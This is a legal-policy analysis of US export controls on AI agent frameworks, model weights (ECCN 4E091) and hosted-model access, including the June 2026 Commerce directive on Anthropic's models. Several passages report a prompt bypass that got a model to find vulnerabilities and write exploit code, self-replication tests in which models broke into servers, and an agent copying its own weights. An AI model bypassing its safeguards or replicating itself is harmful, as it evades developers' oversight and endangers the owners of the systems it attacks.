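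Under 4D004, a general framework's loop, memory and connections to outside tools are not peculiarly responsible for breaking into computers, because they help equally with booking shipping containers and writing reports. A penetration-testing agent might also have a library of exploits and a channel for controlling compromised machines, which would be strong evidence that the vendor specially designed it for intrusion.

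Three products show where these rules lead:

- An open-source framework on a public website is normally outside the EAR.
- The closed framework in the running example is probably 5D992.c if its vendor sells it online to anyone. It could be 5D002, with License Exception ENC available, if the vendor sells it only through negotiated contracts, or EAR99 if its encryption falls outside both entries.
- A closed agent for penetration testing is probably 5D002 if it uses encryption and can carry out attacks. Without the encryption, it is probably 4D004 if it launches or controls intrusion software. An agent that only scans for weaknesses and writes a report may be neither a hacking tool under 4D004 nor a network penetration tool under ENC.

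The table shows whether these products would need a license under the control list, assuming that no restricted party or forbidden use is involved and that the vendor of the encrypted hacking tool has completed the required classification request.

| Product and likely class | Private firm in Singapore | Ministry in Singapore | Private firm in China | Ministry in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source framework, outside the EAR | No | No | No | No |
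| Closed general framework, 5D992.c | No | No | No | No |
| Penetration-testing agent with encryption, 5D002 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penetration-testing agent without encryption, 4D004 | No | No | Usually | Yes |

If an agent combines general office work with security testing, its design records could support more than one classification, so it is probably worth asking BIS for a formal one.

### Is design the right test for agents?

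The main advantage of a design test is that a vendor can apply it before a sale, because the vendor knows what it built, advertised and promised customers. If classification depended on what an agent could be made to do, the vendor would have to predict every prompt a customer might write and every tool they might connect, which even a careful company could not do reliably.

A capability test could also cover a lot of ordinary software. A programming language can be used to write an exploit, and a web browser can help someone find a vulnerable server. Requiring licenses for all such software would slow trade and do little to distinguish dangerous customers from harmless ones. Encryption raised a similar problem, and the government relaxed its broad controls as ordinary commercial software increasingly needed it.

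Security research is another reason for caution, because researchers often use the same techniques as attackers and need to share tools and results quickly across borders. The 2015 proposal on intrusion software covered only specially designed software, but its wording was still broad enough to worry security companies. A test based on capability alone would presumably have worried them more.

However, the design test depends on a program's design being a good guide to its use, which is less true of agents. The logistics firm could replace its shipping instructions with instructions to find weak passwords on a competitor's network, and the framework's code and classification would stay the same. This concern has some practical basis, since the models that broke into servers in the 2026 self-replication tests were ones that AI companies had released for general use.

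The word "modified" in 4D004 might help classify some agent software. If a company adds exploit tools to a general framework and sells the result as a hacking agent, it has probably modified the software for intrusion. But a user who types one malicious prompt may not have modified the program. A saved set of instructions, bundled with tools and sent to another country, would be harder to classify, because the EAR define software as programs and it isn't clear when instructions in ordinary English become part of one.

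The focus on design already has one partial exception. License Exception ENC's paragraph on network penetration tools refers to products that provide penetration capabilities that can be used to attack or disrupt networks. A strict reading might include a general framework that lets a skilled model run commands on other computers. But in the running example, the hosted model supplies most of the skill and the framework only passes its commands to tools, so it seems more natural to say that the framework doesn't provide the capability by itself.

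Changing the test for frameworks might not accomplish much, because the same loop of requests and tool calls can be harmless with a weak model and dangerous with a strong one. A broad control on frameworks would burden thousands of ordinary products, and users could avoid it by switching to an open-source alternative. The objection to the design test is a good one, but it supports controls on models and end uses more than it supports a capability test for every framework.

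A narrower rule for agents that vendors deliberately equip for attacks would be easier to defend. But the existing entries already cover many of those products, so a new entry would have to add something, such as clear rules for saved prompts and attachable tools.

### How BIS could add an entry

BIS can amend the control list by publishing a rule, often to carry out a Wassenaar agreement. Working through Wassenaar has the advantage that other countries adopt similar controls, but it can be slow. The US rule on intrusion software came eight years after the agreement.

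The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) provides another way to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under section 4817, several government departments work together to identify these technologies. They must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technologies, how controls would affect development in the United States, and whether controls would limit the technologies' spread. They must also seek public comment.

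Section 4817 also allows interim controls. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department relied on this power in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. An interim control can take effect faster than a new list entry, but a letter to one company gives other vendors little guidance about their own products.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also classify items under the temporary 0Y521 series. The "Y" is a placeholder for the letter that shows the type of item, so software goes under 0D521. BIS's *Part 774* reserves the series for items that no other entry covers. To add an item, the Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, and the item must either give the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage or warrant control for foreign policy reasons. An item stays in the series for one year unless BIS reclassifies it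 or extends the period.

BIS used this series for AI software in January 2020, when it added certain software specially designed to train neural networks to analyze satellite images and similar data. That entry described a narrow task and specific features, so a developer could compare its product with the text. A general agent framework would be much harder to describe.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 to publish technical thresholds for AI models of concern. A model's test results can be measured, but a framework's results depend heavily on which model it calls, so under a threshold the same program could move on and off the list as the model changes. BIS could avoid this by describing features instead, such as built-in tools for controlling compromised computers, but the resulting entry would be close to 4D004.

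Under the current section 734.7, a new entry would also not affect published frameworks. To control those, BIS would have to amend that section too, as it did for firearm files.

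## Controls on model weights

An agent framework can do little without a model that has trained weights. The United States has put weights on the Commerce Control List only once, through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule created ECCN 4E091 and, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. Its details still matter because a new control would have to settle the same questions, such as how to measure a model and how to treat weights that anyone can download.

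### How ECCN 4E091 worked

The entry covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). Parameters meant every value the model learned in training, so the entry covered the weights file but not the code around it. The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because companies already stored weaker models around the world and foreign developers also offered such models.

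The entry used a very simple network to show how to count operations. In a network with N parameters, each piece of training data takes 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to correct the parameters, so training on D pieces takes 6ND operations. By the same formula, a language model with 500 billion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens (word fragments). Developers also had to count operations used in later fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and sort the data.

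Another counting rule covered models trained on the output of other models, since a developer could use a large model's answers to give a small one much of the same ability with little computing. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated those data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add its training operations too. A model trained with only 10²⁴ operations could therefore have come under the entry if it learned mostly from a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

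The entry excluded published weights, in line with the general exclusion for published technology. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model above the 10²⁶ threshold. It also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, citing small research groups that study model safety and small firms that had built many of the best translation applications on open models.

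The entry also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. The test was again based on compute. Exporters had to work out how many operations it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open model on a set of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. This threshold could rise as open models improved, but better training methods could not lower it. Exporters could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or they could ask BIS to classify the model.

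Many companies take an open model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. The entry exempted these models unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2". If the open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the limit would be 25 percent of that, or 5 × 10²⁵, so a company could add 4 × 10²⁵ operations and export the result without a license under this entry. If the open model took only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, 25 percent would be 2 × 10²⁵, so the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ would apply.

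The entry had two notes numbered 2, which made it unclear what the 25 percent referred to. One note defined operations, which suggests that the 25 percent referred to the original model's training, as in the example. The other exempted weaker closed models, and its figure was the number of operations needed to match the best published model. If the 25 percent referred to that figure, and the figure were 1.2 × 10²⁶, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵, and the company that added 4 × 10²⁵ would have needed a license after all. BIS never enforced the rule, so exporters never had to find out which reading was right.

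### Licenses, foreign models and cloud providers

A company needed a license to send covered weights to any country. Under the licensing policy in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the amendments, BIS would presume denial unless the recipient and its ultimate parent both had their headquarters in the United States or one of 18 other places. These included Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and much of Western Europe, but not Singapore or Malaysia.

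License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let companies based in the listed places receive weights without a license almost anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, if they stored the weights in a facility that met detailed security conditions. The rule also exempted deemed exports to these companies' regular employees, so an American AI company would not have needed a license for each foreign engineer who worked with its weights.

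The rule also covered weights trained outside the United States. Under a new foreign direct product rule, weights above the threshold came under the EAR if the foreign plant that produced them was a controlled advanced-computing item or had one as a major component. In effect, BIS treated a data center as a plant, its AI chips as the machinery and the weights as the product. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on H100s could therefore have needed a US license to send the weights to Brazil, even if it had first fine-tuned the model or compressed its weights.

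BIS added a red flag, its term for a sign that a transaction may lead to a violation, for cloud companies that helped train a covered model for a customer based outside the listed places. Such a company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise, it risked aiding a violation. The red flag did not itself require a license to rent out the chips.

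BIS did not restrict ordinary use of hosted models. Its strategy was based on where model weights and large groups of chips were located, and it expected people abroad to keep using even the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces. The conditions for approved foreign data centers expressly allowed them to offer such access.

### From publication to removal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) published the rule on 15 January 2025, and the rule's docket received 67 public comments. The rule had taken effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Several large AI and technology firms had criticized the rule, while other AI companies supported it. According to Mondaq, the Trump administration argued that the rule would have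 stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the administration still wanted to keep key American AI technology from adversaries.

After the announcement, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and a company that exported covered weights without a license would have broken it, but BIS had told its enforcement staff to ignore the violation. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required the Commerce Department to submit it to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it could take effect.

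GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) answered yes for the non-enforcement policy. Commerce had argued that it was only starting a rulemaking and telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that the instruction to staff was final and applied to every company the Diffusion Rule covered. It agreed that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. The Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed the rescission.

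That decision concerned Congress's right to review the policy. GAO can't make an agency enforce a rule, and BIS did not start enforcing this one. BIS's November 2026 rule removed the Diffusion Rule's provisions, effective 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights and License Exception AIA among the deletions. BIS replaced the chip provisions with narrower controls but did not replace 4E091 with a new entry for weights.

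### What can still reach weights

Closed weights of US origin probably remain subject to the EAR as software or technology. If no other entry describes them, they are EAR99, and any license requirement will usually come from the end-use controls or an is-informed letter.

In May 2025, BIS published a policy statement on training models for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS regards supplying chips or services for this purpose as a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence use. A foreign company that trains such a model could be added to the Entity List if the model could support those uses.

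The policy statement deals with training, but the same end-use controls apply to a developer that sells finished weights. Their weakness is that they usually depend on what the seller knows. The same general model can plan shipping routes or help design a weapon, and a buyer with a weapons project is unlikely to mention it. After the sale, the developer may never see how the buyer uses the weights.

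An is-informed letter can remove that uncertainty for a particular company, as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic did for access by foreign persons. The November 2026 rule gave BIS another such power, which it can use by notifying individual companies or by amending the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the power concerns items that might end up in restricted data centers, so it mainly applies to chips and servers. Weights would still need a letter under a different provision.

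Sanctions apply regardless of an item's classification. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control publishes lists of people and companies with whom Americans generally may not do business. An American AI company generally can't sell weights to a party on the office's main blocking list, even if the EAR would allow the sale. Sanctions work well when the seller knows the buyer's name, but they don't stop sales to a buyer who hasn't been listed yet.

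It is unclear whether model weights fall under an existing technology entry. One candidate is ECCN 4E001, which covers technology for developing intrusion software. Someone who holds the weights of a model that is good at writing exploits can produce such software on demand, so a broad reading might cover those weights. But a person can't learn to write an exploit by reading the weights, and the developer of a general model did not train it solely to write exploits. A company that trained a model specifically to attack computers would have a weaker argument that the entry doesn't cover its weights. BIS wrote a new entry for weights in 2025, which suggests that it did not think the existing ones were enough.

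BIS's language was not entirely consistent either. The preamble to the Diffusion Rule described AI models as software programs, while 4E091 classified their weights as technology, which is what the E denotes. The difference could affect foreign employees in the United States, because the deemed export rule covers technology but not compiled software. It matters little for EAR99 weights but could matter a lot to a company that receives an is-informed letter.

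### Would a weights control work for agents?

Weights are the hardest part of an agent to replace. Open-source frameworks are easy to find, and model designs and supporting code are often public or can be reconstructed. But as the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out, producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. A control on weights therefore restricts the part of the agent that supplies most of its skill, without burdening the many companies that sell frameworks.

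Weights are also difficult to recover once someone has a copy. A company that hosts a model can refuse dangerous requests, keep logs and close a customer's account, but someone with the weights can run the model on rented chips without the developer's knowledge and remove its safeguards more easily. BIS worried that a single diversion could give a terrorist organization permanent access to a model's full abilities. For an agent, later checks on model access would then no longer work, leaving only the checks of the company that rented out the chips.

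Open-weight models limit what controls on model weights can achieve, because a customer who can't get a closed model's weights can use an open model instead. BIS accepted this when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so 4E091 protected only the lead of closed models over open ones. That lead is temporary, so if open models took four months to catch up with a closed model, requiring a license for its weights would delay access to a comparable model by about four months.

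A delay of a few months can still be valuable. BIS hoped that staged release would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights spread. For example, if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, software companies could use it to fix some of them before attackers had a comparable model. But this works only if the defenders get early access and use it. A license requirement that only delayed foreign sales would impose costs on the developer and leave everyone else just as exposed when an open model caught up.

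Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. BIS observed that developers of closed models had found ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. A specialized model well below the threshold might be dangerous, and a much larger model might be harmless. By the entry's formula, a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of one used in the 2026 self-replication tests, would have to be trained on more than 600 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Even a closed model of that size would almost certainly have fallen outside the control, unless it had learned heavily from a larger closed model.

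The compute test has a further problem with agents, because the same weights can accomplish more with better tools, more attempts or more time on a task, none of which adds to the count of training operations. The best defense of the test is that a developer can apply it with simple arithmetic. Developers of advanced models decide before training begins how many operations to use, so they know then whether they will need a license. A test of an agent's abilities would measure the danger more directly, but the result would depend on which tools the tester attached. Compute is probably good enough for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but it is a poor basis on its own for deciding that a model is dangerous.

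Perhaps the most basic objection is that most commercial agents can use a hosted model without moving any weights. A person who uses such an agent to attack a network may get the same help as someone who has the weights, at least until the host notices. A supporter of weights controls could reply that they are meant to keep the host involved so that it has a chance to notice. That's a reasonable answer, but it means the controls depend on the host's monitoring to deal with misuse.

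Export controls on model weights depend partly on the host keeping the weights secure, because a license requirement does not stop theft. The Diffusion Rule tried to address this for weights stored abroad. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, a company using License Exception AIA had to keep covered weights on dedicated devices, vet people with access to the data center and run a program to detect insider threats. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that could reach the weights.

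Stricter rules applied to interfaces fast enough to leak a model's weights within six months. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so about 127 kilobytes a second would be fast enough. This is modest for an internet connection but far more than one user needs to read text. A chat service could therefore have stayed under the limit more easily than an interface that moved large files. The limit could also have slowed an agent that tried to copy its own model to another machine.

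These conditions came with permission to export, so they did not protect weights that stayed in the United States, which a foreign intelligence service might also try to steal. Now that the rule is gone, the conditions no longer apply abroad either. For agents that rely on hosted models, a security standard for the most advanced weights, wherever a company stores them, would probably help more than reinstating 4E091 alone. A license requirement could then cover deliberate transfers of the same weights.

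### The weights in the running example

When the logistics firm in Singapore uses its agent in the ordinary way, the weights stay in the United States, so 4E091 would not have required a license even if BIS had enforced it.

Suppose the AI company now opens its own data center in Singapore and copies the weights there. That is an export, but if the weights are EAR99, it needs no license unless an end-use control, the involvement of a restricted party or an is-informed letter triggers a license requirement. Under the Diffusion Rule, covered weights would have needed either a license or License Exception AIA. As a US company, it could have used the exception if its data center met the security conditions. Licensing for the chips in the data center would be a separate matter.

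The old rule would have mattered much more if the logistics firm had wanted its own copy. A Singaporean company with no parent in a listed country could not have used the exception, and BIS would have reviewed any license application with a presumption of denial. Today, the AI company could probably send the same weights without a license if it found no problem with the firm or its plans. A Chinese parent would give the AI company good reason to look harder at who would use the weights and why, but Chinese ownership alone does not create a license requirement for EAR99 weights going to Singapore.

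The firm's agent could avoid all of this by downloading an open-weight model onto the eight H100s in Malaysia. The published weights are outside the EAR, as they would have been under 4E091. The agent could also train the model further on the firm's shipping records. At full speed, each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all eight would need about a century to use up the old allowance of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

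## Controls on remote access to hosted models

The logistics firm's agent uses a model on the AI company's servers in the United States. Whether the AI company has exported anything to the firm depends on whether using software on someone else's server counts as an export. BIS has generally said it does not in its advisory opinions, written replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license for access to two hosted models, and dropped the requirement 18 days later.

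### The advisory opinions

In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on a provider's machines over the internet. BIS (2009) replied the following January that the service was outside the Export Administration Regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS also decided that the provider is not normally the exporter when customers export data they produced on its machines, because the customers get the main benefit.

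BIS said in the same opinion that a provider is still exporting if it sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR. A US provider also needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Treasury sanctions can apply too. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of an American provider with a user in Iran, which would be exporting a service in violation of sanctions even if it exported no software.

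BIS had restricted remote use before. One license exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, even over a network. BIS told the company that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. The condition was attached to the shipment of the hardware, so it had never made remote use itself an export.

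The second opinion, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (11 January 2011), dealt with a provider's foreign IT administrators, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored on the system. BIS concluded that the provider did not need deemed export licenses for these administrators because it was not the exporter of its customers' data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the two opinions covered few situations and left the burden of compliance on the customer. Burns (2011), who writes about export law, noted that the same problem arises whenever data crosses the internet, because foreign administrators could read it on intermediate servers. BIS later addressed much of this problem through the exclusion for end-to-end encrypted data.

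The third opinion comes closest to hosted models. A company asked about online stores whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that no software is exported, because the foreign user only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The answer was the same even for restricted encryption software and foreign government users. So a ministry in Singapore that needs a license to download an encrypted penetration-testing agent could apparently use it on a US server without one. But BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context", and did not say when.

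These opinions fit hosted models fairly well, with some differences. The provider in the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI company supplies the model and can usually read the requests. The software in the 2014 opinion processed the customer's own data, but a model can also return information the customer never had, such as code that exploits a software flaw. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, but according to Mayer Brown, companies across the industry have relied on the three opinions. BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

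### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

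The two sides gave different accounts of what happened next. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

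On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main instruction, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that until further notice Anthropic had to apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

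The requirement covered a Canadian developer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees, apart from those with US permanent residency. Anthropic could presumably have identified its employees' nationalities from personnel records, but it had no such records for its users and no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

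Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration itself was not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done with more time. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result.

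On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

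Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. It had a small group of known users whom officials could approve by name, while Fable 5 was open to the general public. A license requirement works much better for a product with few, known users.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). By then, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US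 organizations and was still discussing wider access with the government.

### Is access to a model an export?

The first letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technology. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. Both apply only if there is an item to control and a transaction that counts as an export, reexport or transfer.

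Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an item. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers them the "cleanest fit" for export controls. But the letter named the models, and Mayer Brown says this would be the first time that Commerce has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so it was not written with this kind of model in mind. The definition also ties technology to another item, and the letter did not specify which one.

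Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might have avoided the EAR altogether through the exclusion for published software. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic made the model's answers widely available but did not release a copy of the model that people could redistribute.

Even if the weights are technology, a foreign person's use of the model in the United States would be a deemed export only if it revealed the weights. The same Harvard essay notes that BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release. Users of Fable 5 saw neither its weights nor its source code. The 2014 opinion leads to much the same result for a user abroad, because the model stays on the server.

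The government could reply that a model's answers gradually reveal the model. Developers can train another model on those answers, which is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself warned that foreign AI companies do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering a program's source code from its object code. BIS doesn't treat access to object code in the United States as a deemed export, even though such reverse engineering is possible.

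The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, since sending object code to another country is an export. But distillation takes a great many requests, so it could justify a control on customers who send millions of unusual ones, though it doesn't explain why one person asking for help with a spreadsheet should be treated as having received the model.

The government has a better argument that the content of a model's answers can be an export. If a model sends someone abroad working instructions for developing an attack tool, the AI company has arguably exported technology. BIS left this possibility open in 2014, when it wrote that there might be an export of technology. Even if the instructions were only EAR99, an is-informed letter could cover them.

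The purpose of export controls also supports this argument. An American engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign company over the phone has exported technology, and it's hard to see why the result should differ when a model gives the explanation. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* similarly describes the June approach as treating access to an AI capability like sharing controlled technical knowledge.

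But the engineer needs a license only for the explanation, and can still talk to the same company about delivery dates without one. The June letter, by contrast, restricted every use of two models, including uses unrelated to computer security. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would have to justify such a ban as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak.

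Another difficulty for the answers theory is that BIS said in 2009 that customers are normally responsible for exporting the data they produce on a provider's machines. A model's answer might count as such data. The government could argue that the 2009 case was different because an AI company supplies the model that produces the answer and can often read the answer.

Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would seem unnecessary if BIS already had this power. That is some evidence against the government, but legislators also pass bills to settle doubts. Overall, the critics seem right that access to a model is not in itself an export under the published rules, though the government could reasonably claim that some of the model's answers are exports.

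### Can a military-intelligence control cover every country?

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. The June letter applied to everyone outside the United States and to most foreigners inside it. Is-informed letters usually concern particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and BIS has often used them for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown says the section has never before been used to impose a worldwide requirement regardless of country or end use.

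The government's best argument is that hosted access is unusually easy to divert. A Chinese intelligence officer can use an account that someone opened in Canada, and Anthropic could not reliably detect this. A requirement that applied only to accounts in China would have done little to prevent it. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the risk a factual basis.

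This argument is weaker for people whom Anthropic could identify. The company knew who its own employees were, and Lutnick exempted them two weeks later. The letter also reportedly did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would support.

Commerce could have relied on section 4817 for the worldwide reach, since that section is about a technology's importance to national security and does not have the same list of countries. But it requires interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed both steps before it identified the models as emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether other developers would get similar letters.

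Commerce had narrower options, such as the ban on US persons helping certain weapons programs and military-intelligence bodies. That ban already covers services, so Commerce could have used it without deciding whether remote access is an export. It would have applied only to customers that Anthropic knew, or had good reason to suspect, were involved with those programs or bodies.

Sanctions could also be used, since they can cover services directly. The Treasury Department's Russia sanctions already include some cloud services. However, the emergency powers law behind most sanctions protects "informational materials", and the Harvard essay suggests that a model's answers might qualify. The essay also describes sanctions as less reliable than export controls for a ban on all foreigners.

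### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court, but one of its customers, the US legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government over it in Washington, DC, on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion employs developers who work remotely from Canada, and it lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic complied with the directive.

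Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the directive went beyond ECRA and that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models. It also raised the informational materials argument. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

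Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. The current status of the case is unclear, and no decision on the merits appears to be public. The government could argue that the court no longer has anything to decide, because Legion can use Fable 5 again. Legion could reply that Commerce might send the same letter again. If the court accepts the government's argument and dismisses the case, the main legal question will stay open until someone challenges another directive in court.

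### After June

BIS has not published a rule that generally treats access to hosted models as an export. Its November 2026 rule covers remote access to advanced chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services but does not fully overturn it. The older position on hosted software still depends on users receiving no code, software license key or controlled technology.

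The government doesn't normally publish is-informed letters, so another AI company could have received one without the public knowing. The June letter became public because Anthropic had to explain why two of its products had stopped working. A letter about one customer or an unreleased model would be much easier to keep secret.

Lutnick's later letters also did not withdraw the legal theory. He wrote that Anthropic "no longer" needed a license, which implies that it had needed one before. Lawyers today would probably tell an AI company that foreign customers can use its hosted model, under opinions more than a decade old, unless Commerce has told the company otherwise.

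### What a similar letter would do to agents

An agent built on a hosted model depends on a service that the government can stop with one letter to the service's provider. If that happened, the logistics firm would still have its copy of the framework, and the framework's classification would not change, but the agent couldn't choose its next action without the model.

If the AI company disabled the model an hour after the agent had rented the eight H100s, the agent could no longer end the rental. The charges might continue until the booking ended, the agent reached its spending limit or someone at the firm stepped in. A sensible vendor would add an automatic shutdown that doesn't need the model.

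Vendors can also let the framework switch to another model. In June, Anthropic's older models and other companies' products remained available. But a substitute may make different mistakes, so a firm would want to test it before giving it a budget. If Commerce restricted every model with a certain capability, switching between American providers might not help, though open-weight models would still be available.

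Nationality would be harder for providers to check, because an agent's access key does not show which person is behind a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

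Employers might have to keep similar records. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* suggests that global law firms might have to base access to each tool on citizenship instead of role. That would be awkward for many employers, and perhaps unlawful under some countries' discrimination or privacy laws.

Agents complicate the question because one agent can work for several people. The logistics firm's agent might take instructions from a Singaporean manager, use a spreadsheet from a Malaysian colleague and send its report to an American. It might also start a scheduled job at 2 am, when nobody is working. If a release depends on who sees the technology, the nationality of the person who wrote the instruction may matter less than that of the people who read the result. Most of the model's answers in such a job go only to the framework, and no person reads them.

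Licensing organizations would be more practical than licensing individual users. The letter of 26 June took roughly this approach by approving a list of organizations together with their foreign employees. An approved firm could then let all its staff use its agent without checking their nationality at each request. But the exemption, as quoted, did not mention contractors or customers, so an approved US bank might still have needed a license to let foreign clients talk to its agent.

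### The hosted model in the running example

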